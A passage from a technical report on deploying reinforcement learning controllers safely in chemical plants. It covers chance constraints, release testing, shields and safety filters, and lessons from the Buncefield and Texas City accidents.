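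Engineers often meet a chance constraint by adding a safety margin, called a back-off. They might train the policy against a limit of 77%, simulate 1,000 batches with random disturbances, and count those that exceed the actual limit of 80%. If too many do, they widen the margin and train again. Bloor and colleagues describe an algorithm by Petsagkourakis and co-workers that adjusts the margins and the policy together. According to Devarakonda and colleagues, it searches for the smallest margins that satisfy the constraint with the required probability.

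The resulting probability holds only for the disturbances in the simulator. It is also low by the standards of process safety, since at 99% a plant that runs 500 batches a year would still average five violations.

### Learning from plant records

Training on logged data avoids exploration but creates another way to break a limit. The program has to estimate the long-run limit violations that would follow from actions nobody took. Some of these estimates will be too low by chance, and training steers the policy towards the actions it underestimates.

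Conservative Q-learning, which Bloor and colleagues explain, counters this by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the records and raising it for recorded actions. This keeps the policy close to what the operators or the old controller did. However, the method only steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions, and familiar ones can still be dangerous. If operators often ran the vessel at 84% without trouble, the method will not discourage running it at 84%. If the feed valve never jammed during data collection, the policy has learned nothing about jammed valves.

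Records are also a poor test of a finished policy. The basic method weights each past run by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. But most industrial controllers always take the same action in the same state. If the old controller set the valve to 40% where the new policy would set 45%, the run gets zero weight. Equipment also wears, so old runs may not reflect how the plant behaves now. Bloor and colleagues conclude that these methods need more development before process engineers can rely on them. For now, most testing has to happen in simulators.

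### How often trained policies break limits in simulation

In Brandner and Lucia's simulated polymer reactor, the reward included a high penalty for breaking limits. The best policy that moved the inputs directly still averaged 6.3 violations per batch. The two conventional baselines, a fixed-setting recipe and model predictive control with an exact model of the reactor, each averaged 0.14 or less. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers used the same 50 batches to pick this policy as the best of 288 and to report its score.

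Even the policies that set recipe values, which had no violations in 50 batches, could still commit a violation in up to 6% of batches, according to the rule of three.

Montana and colleagues tested their reactor policy with false temperature readings. The policy had been trained with errors of up to 1 K. With errors of 4 K, it still held the limit after an initial transient, but with larger errors the loop overheated.

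Montana and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the policy. The tree reproduced up to 97% of the policy's choices from the temperatures of the loop's two legs. It showed that the policy would turn on all the heaters if one leg was very hot and the other cold. They are not worried by this, because the physics of the loop prevents such a state. But a failed sensor could falsely report one. A simulated test with one reading stuck low would show whether the policy overheats the loop.

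The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real chemical process, is a common test for control of a whole plant. It is unstable without control, and it shuts itself down if, for example, the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, ran it 39 times with various disturbances and changes of target. The plant shut down in 15 runs with only basic control loops, and in none with conventional overrides, which cut production as a limit approaches.

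Alhazmi mainly studied a language model that supervised the basic loops without any training on the plant. It also prevented every trip, but so did a fixed table of rules with the same information and permitted actions. Anyone who reports that a trained policy beats basic control on this benchmark should therefore also compare it with well-designed overrides.

### Deciding whether to release a policy

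*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding from simulator tests whether to deploy a policy, refuse it or abstain. If the decision is to abstain, the plant runs on a conventional controller. The procedure works with any trained policy.

The company begins by writing a "deployment contract". This lists the conditions the policy must handle and how likely each one is, the largest share of scenarios in which it may fail (5% by default), and the fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the scenarios were normal and 30% were stressed, for instance by sensor noise, delays or sticking valves. Each simulated run receives a score:

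score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. This test is lenient, since a run can break limits 20% of the time, have a tail risk of 0.2, spend a tenth of its length recovering, and still pass with a score of 0.82. One of the two test plants was a simulated paper machine, whose limits required the paper's weight to stay within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. Breaking these limits spoils paper but doesn't injure anyone.

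Random testing would spend most runs on conditions where the policy clearly passes or clearly fails. DEPLOY-RL concentrates on the boundary between them. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts a score μ and an uncertainty σ for each untested condition. The next test uses the condition with the highest value of

−|μ − 0.8| + a·σ + b·w

where w is larger for conditions that the contract makes likely. The formula favours conditions that are close to the boundary, poorly understood and likely to occur in service. The weight b grows during the search, so early tests range widely and later ones focus on what matters to the decision. The search took about 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 to 320 for three other methods.

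A small neural network then turns the search results into p, the estimated risk that the policy is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios. This network can be wrong too, so Jang and colleagues measured its errors on 500 other policies, whose true status they determined with fresh scenarios. For an unsafe policy the error is 1 − p. For a safe policy they count it as zero, because only underestimating the risk is dangerous. They sort the 500 errors and take the 451st smallest, q, as a safety margin. This step is called conformal calibration. The decision rule is then:

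- deploy if p + q is at most 0.05
- refuse if p is above 0.05
- abstain otherwise.

If q = 0.02, a policy with p = 0.01 goes into service, one with p = 0.04 leads to an abstention, and one with p = 0.20 fails.

The table gives some results, averaged over the paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. "False approvals" is the share of deployed policies that turned out to be unsafe, and "coverage" is the share of policies that received a definite answer.

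| Method | False approvals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian constraint | 14.2% | 91.6% |
| CPO | 12.8% | 89.4% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Best baseline, a test using several neural networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Constrained training cut the failure rate by more than half compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and testing before release cut it much further. The Tennessee Eastman process was harder than the paper machine, with 5.1% false approvals against 3.7%. When Jang and colleagues set all methods to 85% coverage, DEPLOY-RL had 4.8% false approvals and its closest rival 7.2%, a smaller lead than in the table. The option to abstain contributed most, since removing it raised false approvals to 16.4%. However, abstaining does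 not make a plant safe by itself, because safety then depends on the fallback. The experiments used robust model predictive control with tightened limits as the fallback, and robust control without that extra margin often failed the same test.

### What the DEPLOY-RL guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. This limit is an average over many candidate policies, so it doesn't apply to any single one. If only 8% of candidates were unsafe, a company could meet the limit by deploying every one without testing.

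The proof makes four assumptions. The new policy and the 500 calibration policies must be related as if all 501 had been drawn at random from one pool. The scenarios that determine whether a calibration policy is safe must not have been used in the search or in training the network. The network must stay fixed, and the permitted share of failures must be below 50%, as it would be in any sensible contract.

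The assumption about a common pool is the hardest to meet in practice. Jang and colleagues filled theirs by combining 18 training settings with 28 random starting points. A company would more likely train many policies and submit only the one that looked best, which breaks the assumption. Calibration also takes a lot of computation. Jang and colleagues consider 500 scenarios per policy enough to label it reliably, which for 500 policies means 250,000 simulated runs in addition to the search.

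The guarantee also depends on the contract and the simulator. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. When the method was used on a different kind of plant without retraining, the false approval rate was 12% to 15%. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the simulator against the plant and first running the policy in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but controls nothing. ENEOS did something similar in Yokkaichi before using the policy to control the valves.

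The 5% is the share of scenarios in which the controller performs badly, so in a LOPA it affects how often accidents start. It is not the probability that a safeguard fails on demand (PFD), although a PFD of 5% would fall in the SIL 1 band.

Each Tennessee Eastman run covers 48 hours. If the contract matched real operation, a policy that failed in 5% of runs would have about nine bad runs a year. If one in 50 of those led to a demand on the SIS, there would be 0.18 demands a year, and a separate SIF with a PFD of 0.005 would leave 0.0009 accidents a year. The company in the earlier example tolerates 0.0005, so even though the policy passed the test, the company could not accept it without a better SIF or another layer of protection.

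## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

If a policy passes its simulator tests but would still place too many demands on the interlocks, the company can add a shield, which some researchers call a safety filter. A shield is software between the policy and the plant that blocks or changes unsafe actions. It checks each action before the plant receives it, whereas constrained training makes unsafe actions rarer on average.

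A simple tank shows how the methods differ. Its base covers 10 m², and the level must not go above 4.0 m. Every five minutes, the policy sets how much liquid to feed in over the next five. The maximum is 3 m³, which would raise the level by 0.3 m. The outflow may stop at any moment, so the calculations below assume there is none.

### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp replaces any value above a maximum with the maximum, and any value below a minimum with the minimum. A rate limit restricts how far a value can move in one step. If the permitted range for a temperature setpoint is 60 to 80°C and the policy chooses 95°C, the DCS enters 80°C. If a rate limit also restricts the setpoint to 1°C per five-minute step, it takes 100 minutes to rise from 60 to 80°C, which gives an operator time to notice.

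A clamp's only input is the proposed action, so a frozen transmitter can't affect it, and an engineer can test it in a minute by sending it a value outside its range. It always keeps its output within that range, whatever the policy proposes. This protects the plant only if every value in the range is safe in every state the plant can reach. For the tank, only zero is safe in every state. Adding 3 m³, for example, is safe when the level is 3.7 m but overfills the tank when it is 3.8 m.

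Every installation should have clamps because they take little effort to add, but alone they stop only gross errors. A rate limit can do harm if it slows a move towards safety, so engineers should let the policy close the tank's feed valve as fast as the valve allows and limit only how fast the policy can open it.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Lui Sha described another arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes the usual logic. A monitor calculates a safety margin from the plant's state, and sometimes from the proposed action too. The learned policy stays in control while the margin is above a threshold, and otherwise the trusted controller takes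 over.

The threshold must leave the trusted controller enough room to stop the level rising in time. Suppose a new feed command takes five minutes to have any effect, and the level is 3.4 m with the feed fully open. If the policy keeps the feed open, the level will be 3.7 m at the next check. The trusted controller then commands the valve to close, but liquid flows in for another five minutes and the level stops at exactly 4.0 m. The policy may therefore keep the feed fully open only up to 3.4 m.

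With the right threshold, the tank stays within its limit even if the policy's output is random, so nobody has to analyse the neural network. The guarantee assumes that the trusted controller can recover from every state in which it takes over, and that the measured state is correct. Simplex has to hand over control before the limit is reached, whereas in the Trane trials control returned to the fixed rules after the learned controller had broken a limit by more than a tolerated amount.

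Abrupt switching causes trouble of its own. If the policy resumes as soon as the level drops below the threshold, it may drive the level straight back up, and the two controllers then alternate every few minutes and wear out the valve. Control engineers call this chattering. Requiring a person to reset the switch prevents it. Cao and colleagues instead blend the two controllers:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × trusted action

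where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. If the policy chooses 3 m³, the trusted controller chooses zero and λ is 0.25, the tank receives 2.25 m³. The blend is smoother, but it gives up some certainty, because between the two extremes the plant receives an action that neither controller chose. Cao and colleagues set λ so that the estimated chance of an unsafe action stays below a chosen tolerance, and keep a hard switch for checks on individual actions. They tested the method in simulation and on a real cart balancing a pole, which is a long way from a chemical plant.

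### Shields built from a formal model

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the term "shield" to reinforcement learning for a check that a program derives from a formal model. The engineer supplies a finite list of plant states, the possible results of each action in each state, and a rule such as "the level never exceeds 4.0 m". The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. For each unmarked state, it stores the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

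With the slow feed valve, a state consists of the level and the current feed rate. If the level is 3.5 m and the feed is fully open, the level will be 3.8 m in five minutes whatever the policy does. Keeping the feed fully open would then raise it to 4.1 m, so the shield removes that action. Setting the feed to half open would raise it to 3.95 m, so the shield allows that action.

The slow calculation happens once, before training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that then tells the policy which actions are allowed at every step. If the model includes everything the plant can do, no sequence of allowed actions breaks the rule. Some shields accept a small modelled risk instead. In one of the paper's test games, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still allowed a small number of violations. A plant controller that decides every five minutes and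 takes a 0.1% risk each time would break its limit about 100 times a year.

The main obstacle in a plant is the number of states. Ten measurements, each divided into 20 intervals, give about ten trillion states, before counting valve positions. This kind of shield therefore suits a small, well-defined decision, such as which pumps may start, better than the control of a whole distillation column.

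### The nearest safe action

Control barrier functions avoid the list of states. An engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the limits and zero at the boundary. For the tank, *h* can be 4.0 minus the level. The shield then requires that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − a) × h(now)

where *a* is between 0 and 1. This keeps the plant from using up its margin too quickly, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Assume for a moment that the feed responds at once, and let *a* be 0.5. At 3.7 m the margin is 0.3 m, of which 0.15 m must remain after the next step, so the policy may add 1.5 m³. In the step after that it may add 0.75 m³, and the level approaches 4.0 m ever more slowly.

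When the proposed action fails this test, the shield finds the closest one that passes. This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation that minimises a sum of squares within linear limits. With a single limit of the form b·u ≤ c, where u is the list of actions, no search is necessary. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives the answer as a formula:

safe action = u − b × max(0, b·u − c) / |b|²

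Suppose the tank has two feed pumps and the policy chooses 1.5 m³ from the first and 1 m³ from the second. Their total of 2.5 m³ exceeds the permitted 1.5 m³ by 1 m³. Because both entries of b are 1, the formula subtracts 0.5 m³ from each pump's volume, leaving 1 m³ from the first and 0.5 m³ from the second.

The nearest action may be a poor one chemically. The correction has changed the ratio of the two feeds from 1.5 to 2, which could matter a great deal if they react with each other. Engineers have to add chemical requirements, such as limits on this ratio, to the programme as further constraints.

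The guarantee also fails if the function is wrong. With the slow valve, a tank at 3.8 m with the feed fully open will reach 4.1 m whatever anyone does, although *h* is still positive. A valid function has to subtract the rise that can no longer be prevented. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a barrier function is easy once it is known, and the main challenge is finding one that remains valid when valves and pumps have limited range.

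Learning the model from data has limits. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) had no violations when balancing a simulated pole on a cart. On more complicated simulated walking robots, their filter reduced violations in some settings, and its linear model was too simple.

### A way out at every step

A predictive safety filter does more computation while the plant runs. It uses a model to search for a sequence of actions starting from the current state. The first action must be as close as possible to the one the policy proposed, every predicted state must be within the limits, and the last predicted state must lie in a region where a simple controller can keep the plant within those limits indefinitely. The filter carries out only the first action, then searches again from the new state.

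Suppose the tank is at 3.5 m, the slow feed valve is fully open, and the policy chooses to leave it open. The filter predicts that the level will reach 3.8 m and then 4.1 m, so no acceptable plan begins with that action. The closest acceptable plan feeds in 2 m³ during the second step and then stops, which brings the level to 4.0 m.

If a safe plan exists now and the plant behaves as predicted, the rest of that plan will still be available at the next step, and the simple controller can extend it at the end. As long as the predictions hold, a plant that starts with a safe plan will therefore have one at every later step. To allow for errors in the model, the filter predicts a range of possible states instead of a single one, so engineers have to supply an upper bound on the error.

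That bound is hard to find in practice. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a filter on a small drone. The largest prediction error in the real flights was 0.127 in their units, but they set the bound at 0.052 because there were many outliers. The formal guarantee does not cover errors above that bound. They also softened the limits so that the optimiser could always return an answer. In simulated training, 0.22% of steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% without the filter. That is excellent for a drone, but a company that made the same two compromises in a plant could no longer claim a guarantee.

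### Safe regions for a chemical reactor

These methods try to keep the plant inside a control invariant set, which is a set of states where some permitted action always keeps the plant in the set. This set is usually smaller than the region within the limits. For example, a reactor can be below its maximum temperature and still be impossible to keep there, because the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it.

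Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a simulated chemical reactor in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*. They describe the set by linear inequalities, so checking whether a state is inside it takes only simple arithmetic. Training starts from states inside the set. If an action takes the reactor outside, the policy receives a lower reward and the simulator returns to the previous state so the policy can try again. In operation, a "Safety Supervisor" predicts the next state. If the prediction is outside the set, the program retrains the policy and corrects the action. A stricter version of the set allows for every disturbance up to a known size.

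The method assumes that engineers already have the set and an adequate model. Retraining during operation is also awkward in a real plant, since it would change the policy during a disturbance, with no time to review the new version. A fixed fallback action would be easier to approve.

Calculating the set is the bigger problem. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. A distillation column may have hundreds, according to Bloor and colleagues. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states were safe for a simulated car. A filter using this estimate still allowed some violations. A second filter allowed none. It simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the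 car reached a known safe state.

The car's safe state was standing still. A tank with its feed shut is in a similar state, but a reactor full of reacting chemicals is not, because the reaction continues to produce heat after the feed is shut. A reactor needs a tested procedure for cooling it or stopping the reaction before anyone can build such a filter.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the state leaves the set. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the shield works only inside the set, and the program ends or resets the run if the state leaves. Nobody can reset a plant, so the trusted controller or a trip has to take over.

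A few researchers do without an explicit set. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a project of Imperial College London and Shell, trained a policy for a simulated polymer reactor on records from conventional controllers. A second network estimates the cost of each action, and the program shifts the policy's choice towards lower cost. They report stable control during startup and changes of product. The correction is a useful improvement to the controller, but it is a weak check because the second network is also trained on past data, and both networks can be wrong in situations where the records contain few examples.

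### A correct calculation from a wrong level

All these checks, apart from the clamp, start from measurements. Suppose the tank's feed responds at once, the transmitter reads 3.7 m, and the shield simply fills the available space:

(4.0 − 3.7) m × 10 m² = 3 m³

The policy chooses 3 m³ and the shield allows it, but the transmitter reads 0.2 m low. The true level is 3.9 m, and five minutes later it would be 4.2 m, which is over the tank's limit even though the shield's calculation was correct. A separate level switch at 4.1 m would trip the feed after about 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

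A more elaborate method does not fix this. The barrier function with *a* at 0.5 would permit 1.5 m³ and then 0.75 m³, taking the true level to 4.05 m and then about 4.13 m, so the switch would trip one step later. A predictive filter would base its escape plan on the wrong starting point.

Engineers can build in a margin for sensor error. If the shield assumes the reading may be up to 0.2 m too low, it permits only 1 m³ and the tank stays within its limit. But the margin covers only errors up to that size. If the transmitter freezes at 3.7 m, the shield will permit another 1 m³ every five minutes until the tank overflows.

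Comparing each prediction with the next reading would catch the frozen transmitter. After 1 m³ is added, the shield predicts 3.8 m but receives 3.7 m again, which should raise an alarm and hand over control. The comparison would miss the constant error because a transmitter that always reads 0.2 m low still shows the correct rise, so detecting that error requires another instrument.

### What shields achieved in tests

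Most published measurements come from simulated robots, but *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield on a simulated electricity grid. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step and rejects the action if any power line would exceed its thermal limit. It then searches for a permitted action that changes as few controls as possible.

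| Controller | Steps before the run ended (maximum 200) | Average peak line load (limit 1.0) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | 1,820 |
| Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | 2,412 |
| Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | 611 |

These are averages over 30 runs without deliberate faults. The shield made the policy safer and more productive, so protection does not always reduce performance. Malik calls the limits "hard invariants", yet an average of 187.6 steps means some shielded runs still ended early. This can happen when a shield checks only one step ahead, because an action may be harmless in the next step but leave no good choice in the one after. The random controller's poor result also suggests that a shield cannot make up for a bad policy.

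A filter can also look safe because it rarely lets the policy act. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), learned policies broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without a filter and in none with one. The strictest version of the filter's test, which also required each new plan to reduce a running cost, accepted only 4.4% of the policy's proposals for a robot arm. A modified test accepted 97.1%. Anyone reporting zero violations should therefore also report how often the policy was in control.

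Computing time is seldom a problem for slow processes. The drone filter raised the time per training step from about 2 to 12 milliseconds. In the tests of learned predictive control, solving the full problem took between 5.7 and 39 milliseconds, depending on how far ahead the controller predicted. A cooling controller that acts every five minutes has ample time for that. A fast compressor controller may not, in which case engineers need a rule for what the plant does when a result arrives late.

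### Training with the shield or adding it later

A policy trained without a filter has never had its actions corrected. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added their filter to such a policy, its average score on a simulated flight fell from 222 to 200, out of a possible 250. A policy trained with the filter scored 214. When the filter was added only after training, the system also chattered, because the policy kept choosing actions that would cross a limit and the filter kept blocking them.

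Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, training with a shield need not reduce performance. The result holds if the policy uses the same shield in training and in service, the shield intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set, and the plant's behaviour stays the same over time. No real plant fully meets these conditions, since heat exchangers foul and exact safe sets are rarely available. The practical advice is still to use the least restrictive shield that is safe, and to use the same one in training and in service. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

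Training with a shield creates a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose the tank's shield permits at most 1 m³. Proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 m³ all become 1 m³ and earn the same reward. If the best choice is 0.5 m³, a policy that currently proposes 3 m³ gets no signal that 2 m³ would be closer.

The paper's full title gives two options for what to safeguard, "the policy or the environment". In the environment version, the shield counts as part of the plant, and an ordinary training algorithm learns its effects from experience. In the policy version, the shield is the last stage of the policy, and training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the corrected one. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same for both. For some algorithms with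 random exploration, the individual training updates are also identical.

For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, aliasing does more harm in the policy version, because the calculated effect of a change towards or away from the limit is exactly zero. In the environment version, errors in the network that estimates future rewards can by chance leave a usable signal. The policy version also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

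The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. A proposal of 3 m³ is then penalised four times as heavily as one of 2 m³, so the policy learns to propose actions closer to the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues tried this in a simulated building, where the policy ran a battery and a heat pump and the shield kept the indoor temperature between 18 and 24°C. Without a penalty, the environment version needed about 17 corrections per run and scored −16.1 (closer to zero is better). With a penalty weight of 1, it needed none, but its score fell to −23.1. With a different training algorithm, a weight of 2 cut corrections from 17.5 to 2.2 and slightly improved the score.

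The policy version scored −26.5 without a remedy. Adding a second network to estimate future penalties improved this to about −12.6, the best result for the building, but it still needed 12 to 15 corrections per run and about 12 times the computing time. The environment version with a modest penalty is the sensible place to start. A plant that expects large savings could reasonably try the policy version with the second network.

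### When the shield is removed

Policies can come to depend on having their actions corrected. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained several policies with their filter, using different penalties for corrections, and then tested each policy with and without the filter.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
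| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy that scored best with the filter was nearly useless without it. A larger penalty eliminated this loss of performance, but every policy still broke limits when the filter was removed.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar effect in a computer game. When tested without a shield, agents that had trained without one avoided collisions better than agents that had trained with one, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for each blocked action in training. Only the agents trained without a shield had experienced collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually, so that the agent learns from its own errors. For a plant, this training should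 be done in a simulator.

A shield can stop working in service if its computer crashes, a measurement goes missing, or the optimiser runs out of time. The DCS should therefore accept commands only from the shield and switch to the fallback controller if no valid command arrives. Operators should not be able to bypass the shield while leaving the policy running.

### How much credit a shield can earn

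A good shield reduces the number of demands on the SIS. Suppose a policy's bad decisions would overfill the tank 0.5 times a year, and failures of the transmitter and the feed valve would overfill it another 0.1 times. With a separate SIF whose PFD is 0.005, that makes 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 accidents a year. A perfect shield blocks all the bad decisions and cuts this to 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, a sixfold improvement. If the company then removed the SIF because the shield was perfect, the tank would overfill 0.1 times a year, since a check on commands cannot, for example, close a valve that has jammed open.

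In a LOPA, analysts could count the shield as reducing initiating events or as a protection layer, but must not do both. To count it as a layer against the policy's errors, they would need to show that whatever makes the policy fail would not also disable the shield. At a minimum, the shield needs its own processor and level measurement. To protect against a stuck feed valve as well, it needs another way to stop the flow. Its rules must not come from the same training data as the policy, and the people who retrain the policy must not be able to change them. Technicians also have to test the shield regularly by sending it dangerous commands under realistic conditions, and it has to stop at least nine in ten of them.

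Even then, the shield would usually have to share ordinary control's single factor of ten with any other safeguards in the same DCS.

Frequent corrections also undermine the claim, because a PFD applies only when demands are rare. A shield that corrects the policy 17 times a day is effectively part of the controller, so analysts have to count its failure as a starting event. A company that wants credit for a shield should train the policy to need it rarely, log every correction, and investigate any increase.

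Claiming more than a tenfold risk reduction for the shield would require building it as a safety instrumented function (SIF), to the full safety standard. An optimiser with a plant model would be very hard to qualify. A level switch at 4.1 m with its own shutoff valve does the same job for the tank without needing the policy's proposed action as an input.

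## What accidents and near misses have shown

A separate level switch protects a tank only if it still works when the liquid reaches it. Accident investigators have often explained why such a safeguard failed, and their reports are far more detailed than anything companies have published about learned controllers. People and conventional programs were running the plants when the accidents at Buncefield, Texas City and Institute happened, so only some of the lessons apply to a learned controller.

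### Why failures of learned controllers leave few public traces

The companies that have published accounts of their learned controllers report difficulties, such as the drifting sensors and contradictory limits in the Trane trials, but describe no injuries or releases. The controllers may rarely make dangerous mistakes, or interlocks may keep catching them. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how often an interlock or a trip acted.

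Serious incidents at conventional plants can go uninvestigated. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists eight between 1994 and 2004 that involved one vent system at BP's refinery in Texas City. Two involved fires, and six produced clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. The refinery's owners investigated only three. The board compiled the list after the same vent system released the fuel for an explosion that killed 15 people.

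Companies may also resist disclosure after a serious accident. When the CSB investigated an explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant, Bayer claimed that most of its records contained protected transport-security information. According to the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the company's president later admitted to Congress that it had made this claim partly to prevent a public debate about a toxic chemical at the plant. Congress then amended the law to forbid such claims.

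With a learned controller, investigators also need records that a plant may not keep: which version of the policy was running, what measurements it received, what it output, and whether a limit or a shield changed that output. Without those records, they may be able to establish that a valve was too far open but not why. If a data centre overheats while a policy is running its chillers, the policy may have caused it, but so may the pumps, the sensors or the power supply. A news report about the outage is not enough to determine whether the policy was at fault.

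### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3:05 the next morning, the level reading in the control room stopped changing, although the tank was still filling. The gauge's three alarms all used that reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not respond either. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof.

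The vapour spread in still air until the cloud was about 360 metres across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

*Buncefield* (2011), by the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), traces both failures back several months. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called a contractor, who never found the cause. The site's defect log did not show the 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

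The switch was only 17 months old. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as if the tank's floating lid had reached the switch. Afterwards they were supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped lower, the switch stopped working, because the lower position was meant for testing switches that detect a low level. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. The manufacturer knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites but had not explained what the padlock was for.

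The usual formula for a safety instrumented function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is PFD ≈ λT/2, where λ is the dangerous failure rate and T is the test interval. It assumes that each test leaves the device working. That assumption failed on Tank 912, where the test itself could disable the switch, leaving its PFD at 1 until the next test. More frequent testing would have given technicians more chances to leave the test lever down.

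The switch had its own sensor, as independence requires, but the same contractor installed it and maintained the gauge. People also relied on each device to make up for the other. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauge had become so unreliable. A company that installs a learned controller can fall into the same habit. Its engineers may accept an erratic policy because they expect the trip to catch its mistakes, while its managers may tolerate a faulty trip because it has never been needed.

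A policy filling Tank 912 would have received the same frozen gauge reading. It might have detected the fault if it had been trained on stuck gauges and had also received the pipeline flow rate. The supervisors did not have that rate and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour shortly before the explosion. A policy given only their information would also have missed the increase.

However, the problem could have been noticed without machine learning. At 550 m³ an hour, with nothing drawn off, the tank would have gained about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, while the reading did not change. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed version could already compare the intended movement of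 the fuel with the actual one, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. A plant should have this kind of check working before it considers a policy that infers faults from experience.

One cause was specific to the way the supervisors worked. They let tanks fill until an alarm sounded, and when space was short they sometimes filled past the highest of the gauge's three alarms. An engineer can prevent a reinforcement learning policy from doing this by setting an operating limit in the DCS, which is easier than changing the habits of eight supervisors.

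### Texas City: a full tower that read 78%

The explosion at the Texas City refinery happened on 23 March 2005, while operators were restarting a 52-metre-tall distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve shut. The written procedure required them to keep liquid flowing out, but the control room operator had closed the valve because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

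The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, so a reading of 100% meant a level of about 2.7 metres. The CSB later calculated how high the liquid really was:

| Time | Level reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the transmitter worked by buoyancy. Once liquid submerged its sensing element, the signal depended only on the liquid's density, and technicians had calibrated the instrument for the wrong density. The reading dropped as the liquid warmed and became less dense. The operator had seen the level drop during earlier startups and thought this was normal.

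The backups failed too. Worn parts had jammed a separate high-level alarm, and the glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. A flow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was. Even with that false reading, the problem should have been clear, because 20,000 barrels a day were going in. By these figures, about 105 m³ an hour was accumulating in a tower that held 586 m³ when full. But the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit without showing the flow in beside it.

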